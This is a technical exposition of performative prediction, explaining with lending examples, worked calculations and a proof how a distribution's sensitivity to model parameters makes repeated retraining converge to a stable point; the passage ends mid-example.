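# When retraining settles: the sensitivity of data to model parameters as a condition for convergence

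## When a deployed model changes the data it is trained on

Performative prediction is the study of learning when deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. Lending is the usual example, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with it. A bank fits a model to its records of who repaid and who defaulted, uses it to score new applicants for risk, and charges those with worse scores a higher interest rate. A higher rate means larger payments, so some borrowers default who would have repaid at a lower rate. The bank's next records therefore reflect loan terms that the model helped to set. When the bank fits a new model to those records, it gets different scores, sets different rates, and again changes who defaults. Repeated retraining may or may not settle on a model, and if it does, that model may not be a good one.

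The loop exists in consumer credit, though it looks fairly weak. In the United States, lenders' inquiries lower a person's credit score, but several inquiries within 14 days count as one. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, compared people on either side of that cut-off, who get different scores from the same credit report. One extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Over the next two years, default rose by 3.2 percentage points among people who already had negative marks on their record, and did not change among people with clean records. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, studied the effect of interest rates alone, at a Mexican bank that randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate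 from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 points, from a base of 19%, whereas regulators at the central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on the newest borrowers. Since even a 30-point cut had this limited effect, a bank whose rates move by a point or two from one model to the next should probably expect a small response.

Applicants can also react to the model directly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, regard this as the harder problem for the bank. The bank could in principle account for the effect of rates by predicting default at a given rate, but if customers change their payment patterns to get a better score, the correlations in the old records stop holding. Some feedback instead makes a prediction false, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it.

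### Earlier work on forecasts that alter their target

Economists debated this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Oskar Morgenstern raised it in 1928, in a book partly available in English as *Excerpts from 'Wirtschaftsprognose'* (2012). He argued that an authoritative published forecast changes what people do and so changes the outcome, and he concluded that theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy. The formal reply came in 1954. Let R(P) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes P, so that a correct public forecast is a P for which R(P) = P. Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that such a forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate the proof in *Performative Prediction*, a survey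 that shares its main title with the 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Draw a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side; any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. To find that point, the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. In computer science, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then faces a penalty for altering the features it uses, like parents who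 fill an attic with unread books because a school's admissions model counts the books at home. The 2020 framework of Perdomo and colleagues includes that game as a special case, and it replaces the forecaster who knows R with an institution that keeps retraining its model.

### The distribution map and the two kinds of solution

A model in this framework is a list of numbers θ, its parameters, which for the bank might be the weights in a scoring formula. A data point z is a pair (x, y), which for the bank is an applicant's financial details and whether the applicant defaulted. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on z. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from one fixed distribution, and training means finding the θ with the lowest average loss over that distribution.

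Perdomo and colleagues let the data distribution depend on the deployed model. The *distribution map* assigns to each choice of parameters θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For the bank, D(θ) describes the applicants and repayments it would see if it set its rates with θ. The bank does not normally know this map and sees only data from the models it has used.

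*Retraining*, or repeated risk minimization, means fitting the best model to the data produced by the last deployed model, deploying it, and repeating. The *retraining map*, G, takes the deployed parameters to the parameters that the next retraining returns. With E for the average over the data and argmin for the value that makes the average smallest,

G(θ) = argmin over φ of E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

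and retraining produces the sequence θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ). The formula needs two letters because an analyst with last year's records tries out many candidates φ, while the model θ that shaped those records stays as it was.

A *stable point* is a model that is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns it unchanged:

θ = G(θ).

The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces. It minimizes the performative risk,

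PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, so changing it changes the predictions and the data they are tested on.

A bank can check whether its model is a stable point by deploying it once, collecting the resulting data, and seeing whether refitting gives the same model. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the bank would have to compare it with every alternative on the data that each alternative would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The data collected at a stable point provides no evidence against the model, even when a better one exists.

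A stable point may not exist. In a small example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single guess θ between 0 and 1 at an outcome y, with squared error as the loss. The outcome is 0 when the guess is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The response jumps at ½, which Simon's assumption of a continuous response rules out.

All these definitions assume that D depends only on θ. Deploying the same model in March and again in November must yield the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed in between. In practice, earlier deployments matter, because a borrower who defaulted under last year's rates still has the default on file this year. The assumption also excludes causes of change unrelated to the model, which can have larger effects. Castellanos and colleagues found that losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 points over eighteen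 months, seven times the effect of the 30-point rate change over the same period. A bank that retrains during a recession and sees its parameters move therefore learns very little about feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider the simplicity a virtue because it isolates a single mechanism, which seems fair as long as readers don't take D as a full account of why data change.

### Convexity, smoothness and contraction in one variable

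Whether retraining settles depends on the shape of the loss as well as on D. The terms for that shape come from optimization, and a graph of the loss against one parameter is enough to explain them.

The average loss, as a function of θ, is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. The curve can be a bowl, but it can also have a flat floor or be a straight slope. *Strong convexity*, with constant γ, requires the curve to bend upward everywhere: at a distance d from any point, it lies above its tangent at that point by at least (γ/2)d². *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) gives the standard definitions and the result that a continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimizer. With such a loss, each round of retraining has a single solution.

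The constant γ also limits how far the bowl's lowest point moves when the bowl is tilted. For example, the curve (γ/2)θ² is lowest at 0. Subtracting sθ tilts the curve and moves its lowest point to s/γ. A tilt of s = 1 therefore moves the lowest point by 0.1 if γ is 10, and by 10 if γ is 0.1.

*Smoothness* usually means an upper bound on curvature. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) pairs it with strong convexity, which gives the lower bound. The retraining results also need a bound on how much the loss gradient changes when the data move and the parameter stays fixed. This bound, called smoothness in the data and written β, is the largest change in the gradient per unit of change in a data point. With one parameter, the gradient is the slope of the loss curve. For the squared error (y − θ)², the slope at θ is 2(θ − y), so moving y by one unit changes the slope by 2 everywhere, and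 β = 2. In general, a shift of size w in the data changes the slope by at most βw and therefore moves the curve's lowest point by at most βw/γ. For squared error γ is also 2, so the bound is w. This is correct because the best single guess under squared error is the average of y, which moves exactly as far as y does.

A *contraction* is a map that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed factor below 1. If G is a straight line with slope 0.1, and two banks start from θ = 0 and θ = 1, their models are 0.1 apart after one retraining and 0.01 apart after two. On a graph, this line crosses the diagonal exactly once, at the stable point. Each retraining is a vertical move from the current value to the line, followed by a horizontal move to the diagonal. The moves get shorter each time and close in on the crossing. The economists of 1954 used continuity to show that at least one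 crossing exists, whereas a contraction has exactly one, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem is that G is a contraction when the data respond weakly enough to the parameters, relative to the shape of the loss.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX and 0 otherwise, and the model forecasts this probability as ½ + θX. The loss is squared error. The number μ is the part of the link between X and Y that would exist without any model, and ε, the sensitivity, sets how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. In the bank example, let X = +1 be an applicant with weak finances, X = −1 one with strong finances, and Y = 1 a default. The model then forecasts a default risk of ½ + θ for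 weak applicants and ½ − θ for strong ones. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

Without feedback, ε would be 0 and the true probability of Y given X would be ½ + 0.2X. Forecasting the true probability gives the lowest squared error, so the ordinary solution is θ = μ = 0.2.

With feedback, deploying θ makes the true probability ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The best fit to those data is

G(θ) = μ + εθ = 0.2 + 0.1θ.

A bank that starts from the ordinary solution, 0.2, and retrains repeatedly gets 0.22, then 0.222, then 0.2222. Solving θ = μ + εθ gives the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222.

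For the optimum, write a = μ + εθ. Expected squared error is the variance of the coin plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Because X² = 1, the variance is (½ + a)(½ − a) = ¼ − a² for both kinds of applicant, and the squared gap is (a − θ)². Adding them,

PR(θ) = ¼ − a² + (a − θ)² = ¼ − 2aθ + θ² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The slope of this curve is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, which is zero at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

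| Model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | True probability once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solution | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable point | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Performative optimum | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable model is the only one of these whose forecasts come true. The optimum overstates the risk of weak applicants by 2.5 points but still has the lowest loss, because the overstatement makes their outcomes less evenly split and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Retraining would undo it. A bank that deployed 0.25 and refitted would get 0.225, and further retraining would bring it back toward 0.222.

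The coin's incentives may not carry over to real lending. Duarte and Fonseca show that credit scorers who care about forecast accuracy would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults, while scorers who care about separating defaulters from everyone else would not, because the defaults a score causes then count in its favor. Lending may differ from the coin partly because most borrowers' chance of default is well under half, so raising it makes the outcome less predictable, whereas raising the coin's 72% chance makes the outcome more predictable.

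In the coin example, the model that retraining settles on is nearly optimal, with a loss of 0.2006 against 0.2000. In other cases it can be much worse. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, gave an example in which the outcome z always equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −1 to 1. Refitting gives G(θ) = 0.8θ, so retraining moves any starting model toward the stable point at 0. But the performative risk is (½ − 0.8)θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at 0. Every refit lowers the loss on the current data, yet the models converge to the worst one in the range. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable points and optima lie near each other when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data distribution changes too steeply. Here their bound on the distance is 1.6, which rules out no model in the range,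 since none is more than 1 away from the stable point.

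## How the sensitivity of a data distribution is defined

Measuring how strongly data respond to a model requires a distance between two models and a distance between the distributions that result from deploying them. For models, Perdomo and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between parameters. For distributions, they use the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, or earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other.

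### Moving probability mass

Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have two open credit lines and half have six. The bank deploys a model that penalizes open lines, and afterwards half have one line and half have four. One plan for turning the old distribution into the new one moves the twos to one and the sixes to four. Half of the mass travels one unit and half travels two, for an average of 1.5. Another plan moves the twos to four and the sixes to one, for an average of 3.5. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the lowest average that any plan achieves, which here is 1.5. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) gives the general definition. A plan is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z follows the first distribution, P, and z′ follows the second, Q, and

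W₁(P, Q) = minimum over all plans of E‖z − z′‖.

The plan that requires the least movement need not match what any applicant did. A data point contains both features and an outcome, so changes in outcomes also count toward the distance. If one in a hundred borrowers defaults instead of repaying, and nothing else changes, then 1% of the mass moves from y = 0 to y = 1, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.01.

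A distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the map's sensitivity: the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the parameters.

The definition has an equivalent *dual* form, which concerns averages. Call a function g of the data 1-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most one unit for each unit of distance between two data points. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, a map is ε-sensitive exactly when every such g satisfies

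|E[g(z)] under D(θ) − E[g(z)] under D(θ′)| ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

A plan that moves mass an average distance w cannot change the average of g by more than w. By the theorem, the best choice of g has an average that changes by exactly the smallest w of any plan. In the credit-line example, that g is the number of lines itself. Its average falls from 4 to 2.5, so every plan must move mass an average distance of at least 1.5. The convergence proof uses the dual form because training depends on the data only through averages.

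A bank can also use the dual form to find a lower bound on ε from its own records. If two deployed models were 0.5 apart and the average number of open lines differed by 1.5 between them, then ε is at least 1.5/0.5 = 3. No amount of such evidence gives an upper bound, because another statistic or pair of models might give a larger ratio.

### The value of ε in simple cases

In the coin example, changing θ by Δ changes the probability of Y = 1 by εΔ for each value of X. The optimal transport plan moves that much probability mass between Y = 0 and Y = 1, which are a distance of 1 apart. The distance between the two distributions is therefore εΔ, so the ε in that example is the sensitivity defined here.

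The case that researchers use most is an applicant who adjusts features to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues suppose that an applicant with features x wants to lower a predicted default risk, θ·x′, and pays a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for reporting x′ instead. The applicant therefore picks the x′ that maximizes

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

Setting the derivative to zero gives −θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, or x′ = x − εθ. Under another model, θ′, the same applicant would move to x − εθ′. Pairing each applicant's two positions gives a plan in which everyone moves a distance of ε‖θ − θ′‖. The means of the two populations are also that far apart, so no plan has a smaller average distance, and the sensitivity is ε. In this setting, a large ε means that features are easy to change. The same calculation applies to a pricing benchmark that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, in which the data are Gaussian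 with mean μ₀ − εθ and a fixed spread.

A model can also affect the spread of the data. In a Gaussian example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ consists of a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, and deploying θ produces data with means ε₁μ and standard deviations ε₂σ. If two models' data are generated from the same standard normal draw ξ, the paired points differ in each coordinate by ε₁Δμ + ε₂Δσ·ξ, where Δ marks the difference between the models. Summed over coordinates, the mean squared distance is ε₁²‖Δμ‖² + ε₂²‖Δσ‖², and its square root is at most max(|ε₁|, |ε₂|) times the distance between the models. The map is therefore ε-sensitive with ε = max(|ε₁|, |ε₂|). A smaller ε sometimes suffices. With a single coordinate in which only the spread responds, the smallest valid ε is about 0.8 times this value.

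No finite ε exists if the response jumps. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 when the guess is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The guesses 0.49 and 0.50 are 0.01 apart and their outcomes are 1 apart, a ratio of 100. For 0.499 and 0.500 the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the lower guess approaches ½.

A cut-off can make the treatment of one person jump without making D jump. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that jumps in D are common because institutions often act on cut-offs, as when a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level. That does not seem to follow from the use of cut-offs alone. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, help raises a student's chance of graduating by 20 percentage points, and changing a parameter by 0.01 raises every score by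 0.01. Then 1% of students cross the cut-off, the graduation rate changes by 0.2 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.002/0.01 = 0.2. The ratio does become infinite if many students share exactly the same score, because an arbitrarily small change can then move them all across the cut-off at once. Coarse data, with few distinct scores, are therefore more of a problem for the definition than cut-offs are.

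### What the number depends on

Sensitivity is a worst case over all pairs of models, including models nobody would deploy. Suppose applicants do not manipulate a feature until its weight exceeds 5, and then change it by 3 units for each additional unit of weight. Then ε is 3 over all models and 0 over those with weights below 5. An analyst who can rule out the larger weights should do so before computing ε.

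The sensitivity ε is also a worst case over the directions in which the parameters can change. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (2023) treats data that consist of fixed noise plus a shift Aθ, where θ is the vector of model parameters and A is a matrix. It shows that ε is at most the largest singular value of A, which is the greatest length A can give a vector of length 1. If one weight shifts the data by 3 per unit and another by 0.1, then ε is 3, even for a bank whose successive models differ almost entirely in the second weight. In the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, applicants can change only three of their ten features, so differences in the other seven weights do not move the data.

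The sensitivity ε does not depend on the direction in which the data move. Suppose that a model forecasts an outcome with a single number θ under squared error, and that deploying θ produces the outcome 0.2 + 0.8θ in one population and 0.2 − 0.8θ in another. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling in the first population and partly self-defeating in the second, but both have a sensitivity of 0.8. Starting from 0, retraining in the first population gives 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on, rising towards 1. In the second it gives 0.2, 0.04, 0.168 and so on, alternating above and below its limit of about 0.11. Retraining therefore converges in both populations, though the limit in the first is nine times as large.

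Finally, ε depends on units. Suppose that an analyst multiplies every parameter by c, writing u = cθ, and adjusts the loss so that the predictions stay the same. Two models that were a distance d apart are now cd apart, while their data have not changed, so ε becomes ε/c. One unit of u is only 1/c of a unit of θ, so the slope of the loss shrinks by a factor of c, and the smoothness β becomes β/c. Curvature is the slope of the slope, so γ becomes γ/c². The ratio that decides the convergence guarantee is then

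(ε/c)(β/c) / (γ/c²) = εβ/γ,

the same as before. Rescaling all the data by one factor cancels in a similar way, because it multiplies ε by that factor and divides β by it.

The cancellation fails if the analyst rescales only some of the parameters. If the loss is ½(θ₁ − z₁)² + ½(θ₂ − z₂)² and deploying θ produces the single data point z = θ/2, then ε = ½ and β = γ = 1.

| | Original units | Both parameters × 10 | First parameter × 10 |
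|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ε | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Smoothness in the data, β | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Strong convexity, γ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ρ = εβ/γ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

Rescaling only the first parameter makes the loss much flatter in one direction, which lowers γ, while the other direction still sets ε and β. Yet the loop is the same in every column, because each retraining halves both parameters whatever the units. A ρ far above 1 can therefore be an artifact of measuring one weight per dollar and another per thousand dollars, so other scales are worth trying before concluding that a loop is outside the guarantee. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to other ways of measuring length.

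The relative units of the features matter too. If one feature is income in dollars and another is the number of late payments, income will account for nearly all of the Wasserstein distance. Perdomo and colleagues scale the features in their simulation to have equal variance, which is sensible but not the only option.

### Sensitivity to predictions

The definition so far makes the data distribution depend on the model's parameters. Borrowers, however, usually see a score, an interest rate or a refusal rather than the parameters of a bank's model. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) therefore let the distribution depend on the prediction function f, so two models that give everyone the same predictions must produce the same data distribution.

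This matters most for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the predictions. If the network was the best fit before the swap, it still is, so the loss has at least two lowest points. A strongly convex function has only one, so the usual convergence condition cannot hold for such a network, however weak the feedback. The same loss is usually well behaved as a function of the prediction. For example, ½(f − y)² has curvature 1 in f, however f is computed.

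Mofakhami and colleagues measure the shift in the data with the *Pearson χ² divergence*. If p and p′ are the probabilities or densities under two models, it is the sum or integral of (p′ − p)²/p. Suppose that the default rate rises from 10% to 12%. The divergence is 0.02²/0.10 + 0.02²/0.90, or about 0.0044. For a rise from 1% to 3% it is about 0.040, nine times as large, although the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.02 in both cases. Changes to rare events count for more, and if something becomes possible that had probability zero, the divergence is infinite. Their sensitivity condition is

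χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²,

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions over the population as it was before any deployment.

They also need a constant C that limits how much any deployment can thin out a part of the population. It is enough that every kind of applicant stays at least 1/C as common as before. The loss must be strongly convex in the prediction, with constant γ, and its slope with respect to the prediction must never exceed some M. Retraining then converges if

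√(Cε)·M/γ < 1.

Here ε and γ have different meanings than in εβ/γ, so their values cannot be compared. The result also assumes that averaging two available prediction functions gives another available one, which is not generally true of networks of a fixed size. For such networks with squared error, Mofakhami and colleagues prove the weaker result that retraining gets close to a stable model if 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1. The remaining error depends on how well the network can approximate the best predictor.

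The main example is a loop called resample-if-rejected. The bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ, and a rejected applicant returns with features drawn at random from the original population. The density of features becomes p(x) times (1 − the rejection probability at x + the average rejection probability). Since the average is at least δ, the new density is at least δp(x) everywhere, so C = 1/δ. If h is the difference between two models' predictions, the two densities differ by p(x) times the gap between h(x) and its average. Squaring this, dividing by a density of at least δp(x) and integrating over x gives a divergence of at most 1/δ times the average of h², so ε = 1/δ as well. With the loss ½(f − y)² and outcomes coded as 0 or 1 − δ, γ is 1 and M is 1 − δ. The condition becomes (1 − δ)/δ < 1, which requires δ > ½. The bank would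 then reject even its safest applicants more than half the time, which would be unusual. For networks of fixed size, δ must exceed about 0.67.

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, a paper they have since revised, change how one measures the difference between predictions. They average it over the population that the deployed model produces, instead of over the original population. They still assume that C is finite, but it drops out of the condition, which becomes

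√ε·M/γ < 1.

In the resample-if-rejected loop, the quantity under the square root then grows no faster than δ^(−3/2) as δ shrinks, compared with δ^(−2) for the earlier product Cε. At δ = 0.01, these rates give roughly 1,000 and 10,000, up to a constant. The bound is considerably smaller but still far too large to guarantee convergence at that value of δ.

The χ² definition excludes some feedback loops that the Wasserstein definition handles easily. If the applicants who move from x to x − εθ are a finite list of people, as in a real dataset, a slightly different model moves them to slightly different points, where the first model put nobody. The Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions is tiny, but the χ² divergence is infinite. If the data space is bounded, a finite χ² sensitivity implies a finite Wasserstein sensitivity to predictions, so in that respect the χ² assumption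 is strictly more demanding. It does, however, leave more freedom in choosing the loss function.

Mofakhami and colleagues show that retraining may not converge when sensitivity is defined using Wasserstein distance between data distributions and differences between model predictions. In their counterexample, a model predicts (a/ε)x, where a is between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves every applicant to the point x = εa. The loss is lowest when the prediction there is 3.75, so the next model's slope a′/ε must satisfy (a′/ε)·εa = 3.75, or a′ = 3.75/a. Starting from a = 1.5, retraining alternates between 2.5 and 1.5 forever. Making ε smaller moves the data less but makes the model steeper, and the cycle stays the same. The χ² condition excludes this example because the two populations are at different points.

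Sensitivity can also be measured with *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses it to measure sensitivity to the predictor. This suits the paper's goal of producing sets that contain the true outcome with a stated probability, because containing the true outcome is an event. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) gives results for both Wasserstein and total variation sensitivity. Like χ², total variation does not measure how far people move. For example, if every applicant cuts a debt by one cent, to an amount that nobody owed before, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

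Prediction-based measures may not directly capture what people respond to, since many populations react to decisions, as Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge. Two models that give different scores but approve the same applicants should often produce the same data, but none of these definitions requires that.

### Sensitivity of the loss gradient

Retraining uses the data only to find the lowest point of the average loss, so a definition of sensitivity can bound the change in the loss's gradient directly instead of the distance between distributions. The *gradient sensitivity* is the smallest L such that, for every candidate φ and every pair of deployed models θ and θ′, switching from D(θ) to D(θ′) changes the gradient of the average loss at φ by at most L‖θ − θ′‖. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most L/γ per unit of change in the deployed model, so retraining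 is a contraction when L/γ is below 1.

*Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) gives the link to the Wasserstein definition. Smoothness in the data means that the gradient's component along any fixed direction changes by at most β per unit of distance between data points. By the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, the component's average then changes by at most β times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. Hence L ≤ εβ, and any loop that meets εβ/γ < 1 also meets L/γ < 1.

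The gradient can change little even when the data distribution shifts a lot. With a quadratic loss such as ½‖θ − z‖², as Anagnostides and colleagues note, only the mean of the data affects the solution. Suppose a model θ ≥ 0 predicts an outcome under this loss, and each unit of θ raises the outcome's mean by 0.1 and its standard deviation by 5. The data then shift by about 4 per unit of θ in Wasserstein distance, so εβ/γ is about 4, and the usual theorem, which requires a value below 1, doesn't guarantee convergence. But the gradient depends on the data only through the mean, so L/γ is 0.1 and retraining converges quickly.

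*Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) made a similar assumption before the performative prediction framework appeared. In its setting, an opponent picks each round's loss in response to the learner's current decision, and the gradient of that loss must vary continuously with the decision. The setting need not involve a data distribution.

A drawback of L is that it depends on both the population and the loss. If a bank switches from squared error to another loss, ε stays the same, but the bank must work out L again. However, L is easier to estimate. Given records from two deployments, an analyst can compute the average gradient at the same φ on each set and divide the difference by the distance between the models. As with ε, this gives only a lower bound.

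Curvature can also be averaged over the data. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the loss to be strongly convex at every data point, but Farina and Perdomo point out that squared error does not generally meet this condition. In a model with ten weights, many changes to the weights leave a given applicant's score the same, and that applicant's loss is flat in those directions. The average loss over a varied population may still curve in every direction. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) requires only that this average be strongly convex for every distribution that could arise, which is a strictly weaker assumption.

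Retraining can converge even when all of these measures are infinite. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Deploying a prediction f makes a video's average watch time equal to a fixed component plus b·f. It can also change which videos people see, arbitrarily abruptly, provided that no video's share falls to zero or rises from zero. Under squared error, with no restriction on the form of f, the best prediction for each video is its average watch time, however often the video appears in the data. Retraining therefore converges whenever b is between −1 and 1, no matter how sharply the mix of videos responds. The argument depends on being able to fit each video separately. If the platform had to use a straight-line formula, improving the fit for one video would worsen it for another, so the best formula would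 depend on the mix.

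## Why low sensitivity makes retraining converge

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three premises: the loss is strongly convex in the parameters with constant γ, its gradient is smooth in the data with constant β, and the distribution map has sensitivity ε. Let ρ = εβ/γ. For any two models θ and θ′, whatever the value of ρ,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, θ*, and retraining converges to it from any starting model θ₀, with

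‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

### The proof

Suppose one bank has deployed θ and an otherwise identical bank has deployed θ′. Each retrains on its own data, and the new models are a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′). The proof bounds the distance between a and b. Let F and F′ be the average losses on the first and second banks' data, as functions of the candidate parameters. Then a minimizes F and b minimizes F′.

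Strong convexity comes in first. A strongly convex function lies above its tangents by a quadratic margin, so

F(b) ≥ F(a) + ∇F(a)·(b − a) + (γ/2)‖b − a‖²,

F(a) ≥ F(b) + ∇F(b)·(a − b) + (γ/2)‖b − a‖².

Adding the two lines cancels the values of F and leaves

(∇F(b) − ∇F(a))·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

Because a is the lowest point of F, moving from a toward b cannot lower F, so ∇F(a)·(b − a) is at least zero. Dropping that term gives ∇F(b)·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖². So if the second bank's model is far from the first bank's best fit, the first bank's loss must be steep at the second bank's model.

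The second bank's loss is not steep at b, since b is its lowest point. Moving from b toward a cannot lower F′, so ∇F′(b)·(b − a) ≤ 0. This uses only the fact that b is a minimizer and that every model on the line between a and b is allowed. Subtracting,

(∇F(b) − ∇F′(b))·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

As with gradient sensitivity earlier, smoothness in the data means that switching from D(θ′) to D(θ) changes the average gradient at b by at most β times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The left-hand side is therefore at most β times that distance times ‖b − a‖.

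Sensitivity limits the Wasserstein distance to ε‖θ − θ′‖. Putting the pieces together,

γ‖b − a‖² ≤ εβ‖b − a‖·‖θ − θ′‖,

and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ gives the inequality for G. (If a and b are equal, there is nothing to prove.)

Banach's fixed-point theorem does the rest. When ρ is below 1, each change of model is at most ρ times as large as the one before, so all the changes together add up to at most

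‖θ₁ − θ₀‖(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/(1 − ρ).

A sequence that moves only a finite distance in total has a limit, which is an allowed model if the set of allowed parameters is closed. The limit is a stable point because retraining is a contraction and therefore continuous. There is only one stable point. If two were a distance d apart, retraining would leave both in place but also bring them within ρd of each other, which is possible only if d = 0.

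### What the proof needs

The 2020 theorem required *joint* smoothness, meaning that β also bounds how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. The proof above doesn't use that bound, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the theorem with smoothness in the data alone. This can make the condition on ε much looser. For example, the loss 50θ² − zθ has gradient 100θ − z, so γ is 100 and the gradient changes by 1 per unit of z. The condition is therefore ε < 100, whereas joint smoothness would make β 100 and the condition ε < 1. The retrained model is the average of z divided by 100, so ε < 100 is the accurate condition.

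Strong convexity of the average loss is enough, as noted earlier. If a stable point is known to exist, the average loss only needs to be strongly convex on the data that point produces. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao list this second condition as the weakest of three versions of the premise. Setting θ to the stable point in the proof shows that it is enough for convergence.

A stable point can exist even when sensitivity is high. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists whenever the set of allowed parameters is closed, bounded and convex, the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and ε is finite. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and gives no way to find the point. When the ratio is below 1, there is only one stable point, and plain retraining converges to it.

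Comparing losses also shows why curvature has to be strong. Moving a distance d to the best fit on fixed data lowers the average loss by at least (γ/2)d². Deploying the new model then shifts the data by up to εd, which, by a lemma of Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, changes the difference in loss between the old and new models by up to εβd². Both quantities scale with d², so which is larger doesn't depend on the step size. (This rough comparison would require ρ < ½, but the proof requires only ρ < 1 because it compares slopes instead of losses.) If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the gain can be smaller than any fixed multiple of d², and then even weak feedback can prevent convergence.

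### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose that a model forecasts an outcome with one number, θ, under squared error, and that deploying it makes the outcome equal to 1 + 0.5θ. The best fit is the outcome itself, so retraining takes θ to 1 + 0.5θ. Since β = γ for squared error, ρ = ε = 0.5. Starting from 0, the models are

0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375, …

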